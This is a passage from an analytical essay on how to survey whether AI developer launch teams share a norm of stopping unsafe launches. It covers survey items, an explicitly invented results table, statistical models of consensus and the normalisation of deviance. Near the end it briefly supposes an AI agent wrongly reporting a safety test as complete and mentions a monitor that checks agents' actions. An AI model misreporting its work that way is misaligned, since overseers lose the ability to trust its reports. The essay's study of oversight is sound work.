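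How OpenAI treats dissent could affect what other employees expect. In early October it fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" that safety requires. Curi interprets the firings as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent is limited. Employees who agree may become less willing to object to a launch, while those who believe the company's explanation may conclude only that they should be careful with sensitive information. A survey before and after the firings could have shown which interpretation was more common and whether this varied by team.

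The executives and researchers may agree about the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival developers, according to two people who attended the meeting. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers' earlier calls for restraint were all conditional on several companies stopping at once, and that none committed to move first. Bicchieri describes the same kind of conditional preference in individuals. A developer whose employees all want to slow down may still carry on because it expects its rivals to, and no norm inside its launch teams would remove that expectation.

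### A survey that would measure the norm

A survey could separate these explanations if it asked several members of the same team about themselves and about each other. It would not need many questions:

- Own preference: "I would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test."
- Estimate of others: "Out of every ten people on your team, how many would agree with that?"
- Own expectation: "I expect a colleague who finds a safety test unfinished to stop the launch."
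- Perceived expectation: "My colleagues would expect me to stop the launch if I found a test unfinished."
- Independence: "I would stop the launch even if I thought nobody would back me."
- Experience: "When did someone on this team last ask for a delay because of a safety test, and what happened?"

The table shows invented results for five teams. The first column of figures is the share of members who would rather miss a deadline, the second is the members' average estimate of that share, and the third is the share who expect a colleague to stop the launch.

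| Team | Prefer a delay | Estimated to prefer a delay | Expect a stop | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 90% | 90% | 90% | A shared norm, backed by commitment |
| K | 90% | 90% | 10% | Commitment without a norm |
| L | 90% | 30% | 10% | Pluralistic ignorance |
| M | 30% | 80% | 90% | A norm that rests on a mistake about colleagues |
| N | 50% | 50% | 50% | Possible subgroups, if the answers follow job or seniority |

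A survey that measured only personal commitment would give Teams J, K and L the same score and rank Team M last, although M might delay launches as reliably as J. If nearly everyone on Team K also answered yes to the question about independence, the team might delay launches just as reliably without any norm.

The unit of analysis should be everyone who worked on a particular launch, including contractors and managers, regardless of the organisation chart, because they are the people who could have stopped it. The survey should record each respondent's role, so that researchers can check whether builders and testers answer differently, and should leave out newly formed teams.

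Most members of each team would have to respond to a survey. If ICC(1) is 0.20, similar to the published values for safety climate and psychological safety, the reliability of the team averages, ICC(2), is 0.67 with eight respondents per team and 0.50 with four. The missing answers might also be the most informative, if the people who don't respond are those afraid to object to a launch.

Anonymity is harder to protect in this kind of survey than in most, because a team's results can reveal individual answers when its members agree. If a team's average on a five-point scale is 1, its manager can tell that every respondent answered 1. Leaving out names or setting a minimum team size doesn't prevent this. The safest arrangement would be for outside researchers to keep the team-level results and give the company only the spread of scores across unnamed teams. Managers could no longer use the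 survey to identify a struggling team, but employees would have less reason to give the approved answer.

An outside body should run the survey, because employees who own shares in their company may hesitate to give answers that could lower its value, and executives may prefer not to publish a bad result. A university or regulator could agree in advance with several developers on the questions, the publication date and the statistics to report, including response rates, rwg and both ICCs. Using the same questions at several companies would also show whether high scores were limited to one developer.

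The researchers could then compare each team's answers with its launch records. Teams like J and K would be the most informative, since their members are equally committed but differ in what they expect. If both kinds of team asked for delays equally often, counting committed people would be good enough. If teams like J asked more often, and differences in management or workload could not explain the gap, the norm would probably have an effect beyond individual motivation.

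## Cases in which the distinction fails

A survey that compares equally committed teams with different expectations assumes that members stay long enough for expectations to form, that each has a similar say in what the team does, and that the team's conduct depends on what its members decide. When an assumption like these is false, the question of whether a norm is shared or summed may have no clear answer, or the answer may not help to predict conduct.

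### Agreement by hiring

If a developer hires only people who would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test, the members of a new team may agree about this before they have influenced one another. A single survey can't distinguish this agreement from agreement that developed at work.

Repeated surveys are more informative, because people who became alike by working together must once have been less alike. But comparing ICC(1), the share of variation that lies between teams, from one survey to the next can mislead. ICC(1) can stay the same even when teammates come to agree much more. For example, if the variance is 0.25 between teams and 0.75 within them, ICC(1) is 0.25, and it is still 0.25 if those variances fall to 0.10 and 0.30 over the next year. ICC(1) can also rise without any convergence. In *Team‐level identification predicts perceived and actual team performance*, a study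 of sports teams, teammates differed about as much at the end as at the start in how strongly they identified with their team, while the differences between teams appeared to grow.

Lang, Bliese and de Voogt (2018), in *Modeling consensus emergence in groups using longitudinal multilevel methods*, proposed a model that tracks disagreement within groups separately. Lang, Bliese and Runge, in *Detecting Consensus Emergence in Organizational Multilevel Data*, explain how it works. The model first accounts for the average trend across all groups, each group's own starting point and trend, and each person's lasting tendency to give higher or lower answers than the rest of the group. It then estimates whether the remaining variation shrinks from one survey to the next:

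standard deviation at survey t = σ × exp(δ × t)

Here t is 0 for the first survey, 1 for the second and so on, σ is the standard deviation at the first survey, and δ is the rate of change. If σ is 1 and δ is −0.15, the standard deviation goes from 1 to 0.86 to 0.74 over the first three surveys. Members are converging if δ is negative and diverging if it is positive.

The table gives some published estimates. Those for the mock juries and the training platoons come from Lang, Bliese and Adler's *Opening the Black Box*. The values are only roughly comparable because the time between measurements differed.

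| Groups | What members rated | δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 mock juries | The defendant's guilt | −0.33 |
| 32 teams of psychology students | The team's cohesion | −0.15 |
| 34 US Army companies | Their job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| 42 US Army training platoons | The platoon's cohesion | 0.03 (not significant) |

The jurors watched a hypothetical robbery trial and gave their opinions before and after deliberating, and again once the jury had reached a verdict. The unexplained variance in the model of their opinions, which were given on a 100-point scale, fell from 643 to 172. Part of the fall may be due to a change in the questions, since the last ones asked how far jurors agreed with the verdict. In the platoons, recruits rated cohesion more highly as training went on but did not agree about it more, so a rising average is not a sign of convergence.

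At the company that hires committed people, the model should find little disagreement at the first survey and a δ near zero. A team that developed its agreement through working together should start with more disagreement and have a negative δ. The difference should be clearest for the item "I expect a colleague who finds a safety test unfinished to stop the launch." Newcomers can all arrive with the same preference, but most of them don't yet know what this team does. (Some may bring a shared expectation from a previous employer, or infer one from the company's reputation.)

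Colleagues can converge without forming a norm, because they can change what each other privately wants. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that people's private ratings of moral dilemmas varied less after group discussion. A team discussion at an AI developer could similarly make everyone more committed to safety without creating any rule between them. A negative δ on the personal-preference item would then show that the team had influenced its members, but not that it had a norm.

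Departures can also look like convergence. If the only dissenter on a team resigns, disagreement disappears even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with only the people who answered every survey. The analysis also requires a lot of data. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, detecting a δ of −0.15 with reasonable confidence took about 900 answers (for example, 30 teams of ten surveyed three times), and detecting a δ of −0.08 took about 3,000. The model also works poorly if most answers are at the top of the scale, as they may well be in a safety survey.

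Baurne (2025) warns in *Statistical Aspects of Group Dynamics* that a wrongly specified model can produce misleading evidence of convergence, and that sometimes the data can't identify the process. Lang and colleagues point out that researchers still don't know whether safety climates form because members of a unit become more alike or because the averages of different units move apart.

### Unequal authority

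In Team F, four members were certain that the team had a norm of stopping launches, and the fifth was certain that it didn't. If the fifth member approves launches, neither the team's mean nor its rwg shows what the team will do, because both weight every answer equally.

Counting only the approver's answer would not solve the problem, because one approver might launch whatever the others thought, while another with the same opinion might give way if all four objected. A researcher could ask the approver, "Would you approve a launch if everyone else on the team wanted to wait?" Better still, the researcher could find earlier launches on which the approver and the team disagreed, and see who prevailed.

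The effect of an objection also depends on what the organisation has decided in advance. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a culture that lets a junior pilot override a senior one. The override holds only if the organisation has accepted occasional short-term losses to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise, people have to argue the matter again each time. An auditor should therefore ask what happens by default after an engineer objects. Four members without formal authority may have considerable power if the launch waits until somebody answers her, but their shared expectation may change nothing if the launch goes ahead unless she persuades the approver.

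Appointing an official critic is not an easy substitute for this kind of authority. According to Kroll and colleagues, a designated devil's advocate has limited effects in experiments when the dissent is not authentic or the others regard it as a formality.

The little evidence available suggests that a respected leader may not bring everyone round to the same view. Lang and colleagues compared Army platoons according to how highly recruits rated their drill sergeants early in training. In platoons with high ratings, the unexplained variance in views about cohesion rose from 0.34 to 0.43, while in those with low ratings it hardly changed (0.37 to 0.36). They suggest that recruits who struggled may have felt more estranged under a leader whom others admired, but caution that the result is exploratory. *Exit, Cohesion, and Consensus*, a study of adolescents, found very low consensus in peer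 groups with clear leaders, even after controlling for how people came to join them. Neither recruits nor adolescents are much like a launch team. Baurne lists unequal contributions and emerging leaders among the patterns for which researchers still need better statistical models.

### Agreement on a poor standard

A team can be committed to safety, share a norm and have the authority to act on it, yet still work unsafely because its standard for "safe enough" has dropped. Such a team might do well in a survey, as the Snorre A platform did before its blowout. We could still determine whether the team shared a norm, but we could no longer infer from that whether it worked safely.

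The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case and applies her analysis to AI. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against launching the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing joints in the rocket boosters. They lost the argument, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

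Vaughan traced the decision to a process that had begun years earlier, which she called the normalisation of deviance:

1. Engineers noticed that the O-rings were eroding in flight, and openly documented it.
2. The shuttles returned safely, so people began to treat the erosion as acceptable.
3. Each further safe return made the next launch easier to approve.
4. As the schedule slipped, the burden of proof reversed. People had once had to show that a flight was safe, but now those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe.

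On this account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe. They did not knowingly trade lives for the schedule.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a shortcut causes a disaster in one launch out of 50. A team that takes the shortcut 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of avoiding disaster every time, and after 20 successes it may regard the shortcut as proven.

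Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind such failures are present at AI developers:

- Production pressure: developers compete to release models first, so a test that might delay a launch looks like an obstacle.
- False assurance from past success: each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- Structural secrecy: the ordinary division of labour can keep what a safety team knows from the people who decide about launches, even if nobody hides anything.
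- Weakening of independent oversight: developers largely define, conduct and enforce their own safety evaluations. Boeing's employees similarly did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX aircraft that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail.

The analogy faces several objections, most of which Barkett and colleagues raise themselves. The main one is that safety researchers' resignations and companies' policy revisions could also occur at an organisation that is learning under difficult conditions. They propose examining whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalisation. This is a sensible test, and researchers could apply it to the pledges to pause that several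 developers have weakened. It will give a clear answer only if safety findings and competitors' releases don't arrive in the same few weeks.

A second objection is that an engineer can measure an O-ring's erosion but often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, since people can't correct a problem they can't see. But it also makes deviance harder to diagnose, because deviance requires a standard to deviate from, and AI developers have had little time to establish one. In some cases where a norm seems to have weakened, there may never have been a norm.

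AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The reply is that awareness does not prevent drift if the organisational structures that cause drift remain. That may be true, but Barkett and colleagues admit that it is harder to verify than to assert.

The three main cases, which include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, were chosen because investigators had examined them exhaustively after they went wrong. They can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster, because an organisation that relaxed an unnecessarily strict rule with no ill effects would hardly attract the same attention.

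To detect a slipping standard, an auditor has to compare the team's present habits with a separate benchmark. Suppose a team completes 98% of its planned safety tests before its first launch, then 94%, 89% and 83% before the next three. Each figure may seem reasonable next to the previous one, so the auditor has to compare the latest figure with the first to see how far the team has moved. The auditor should also check why the team dropped each test, because some of the original tests may have been useless.

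### Units that keep changing

Nolan's figure of more than 5,000 employees at Anthropic doesn't show how many of them have worked together long enough to know what to expect of one another. A launch team of ten that replaces its longest-serving member every month will have none of its original members after ten months. The team may still have the same norm if each newcomer learned it from those already there, or it may have kept its name but lost the norm. Conversely, after a company reorganises, ten people who now work on three different teams may still hold one another to their old norm.

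Many engineers also belong to more than one group at a time. Statisticians can represent this with a multiple-membership model. If an engineer spends 60% of her time on a launch team and 40% in a research group, the model could treat the influence on her answers as

0.6 × (effect of the launch team) + 0.4 × (effect of the research group)

Lang and colleagues knew of no work on how belonging to several groups affects the way agreement grows. The weights may also be wrong, because an engineer might care most about the opinion of former colleagues at another developer, with whom she spends no working hours.

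A survey could ask each respondent to name the people whose reaction would matter most to her if she stopped a launch. If most of them are on the launch team, the team is a suitable unit to study. If most belong to a professional network that spans companies, a weak result for the team may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong group.

Surveys also miss people who leave or stop answering. Baurne studied trust in teams founding new companies and built a model that jointly estimates members' trust, their risk of leaving and their chance of skipping a survey. If people with low trust are less likely to respond, as in her example, the remaining answers would look too favourable. Her method can correct for this only by making assumptions about why answers are missing, which the survey data can't confirm. Interviews with people who have left an AI developer could provide some of the missing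 information, particularly if an outside body conducted them.

### Rules and pay

Suppose a developer installs a release gate, meaning software that blocks a launch until a list of tests is complete. A team might then finish every test even if its members cared nothing for safety and expected nothing of one another. A bonus for completed tests could have the same effect. The team's good record would be evidence of neither a shared norm nor individual commitment to safety, since under both the collective and the individual position, safe conduct comes from the team's members.

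This may be good for preventing accidents, because a company that relies less on its employees' goodwill suffers less harm when that goodwill fails. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle that factory machines should make it mechanically necessary for a worker to perform the safe act before continuing with the task.

Even when a rule requires a test, people still decide what counts as passing. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run on its deposits, and it collapsed. Running the test would have satisfied a rule that merely required one. Similarly, an AI team that can't skip a test might be able to lower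 the pass mark.

Researchers can check whether anything besides the gate produces safe conduct by looking at decisions the gate doesn't cover. If engineers also ask for delays over tests that aren't on the list, they must have another reason for doing so. The effect of pay is easiest to see when a company changes its bonuses, especially if it changes them for some teams before others. If a team becomes careless as soon as the bonus for completed tests ends, its earlier care probably didn't come from a strong norm or commitment.

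A company's rule and a team's norm can become hard to separate over time. After a year of being required to complete their tests, engineers may come to expect it of one another, much as a good safety climate can make workers more motivated. The team might then stay careful even if the company dropped the requirement. Its norm would be genuine even though it began as a rule that nobody on the team had chosen.

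### Work done by AI agents

A staff survey covers only people, so it may capture less of a developer's conduct as AI agents do more of the work. This is an inference from figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 to show the pace of AI development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, where an automatic monitor checked their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Humans are still involved, since Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% figure is also uncertain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads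 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

If an agent runs a safety test and wrongly reports that it is complete, the engineers' expectations of one another matter only if somebody checks. A survey could therefore include an item such as "On this team, we expect whoever supervises an agent to check the tests it reports as finished." Launch records would be more useful if they stated whether a person or an agent ran each test and who reviewed the result. An auditor could then see how much of the conduct the survey covered.

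### Culture as something to install or score

A more general objection applies even to a stable team of humans who make their own decisions. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warned in 2009 that engineers often treat culture as a technology that a company could install, like an operating system. On her view, culture is a set of norms, meanings and practices that has a history and involves differences in power. It affects which actions people can imagine taking and which they regard as legitimate, but its effects on risk are not predictable like those of a mechanism. A company can't make its teams safe by adding a culture programme, and an average of survey answers would leave out most of what Silbey means by culture.

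This is a strong objection to installing a culture, but a weaker one to measuring part of it. In Team J, 90% of members expect a colleague to stop a launch, compared with 10% in Team K. These figures don't describe either team's culture, but they would give an auditor good reason to examine Team K's launches first. At American nuclear power stations, survey scores were related to several separate indicators of plant performance, although the surveys can't have captured everything about how the plants worked.

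Changing one part of a culture can also be worthwhile. In the experiments with supervisors, changing what supervisors talked about with their crews improved safety. Kroll and colleagues accept that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety when they help people overcome barriers such as hierarchy.

The case for partial measures is weakest when a company rewards the score itself. If a manager's bonus depends on how many of her team say they would expect a colleague to stop a launch, she can raise the figure by telling them what to answer. Differences between teams might then show only which managers had told their teams what to answer.
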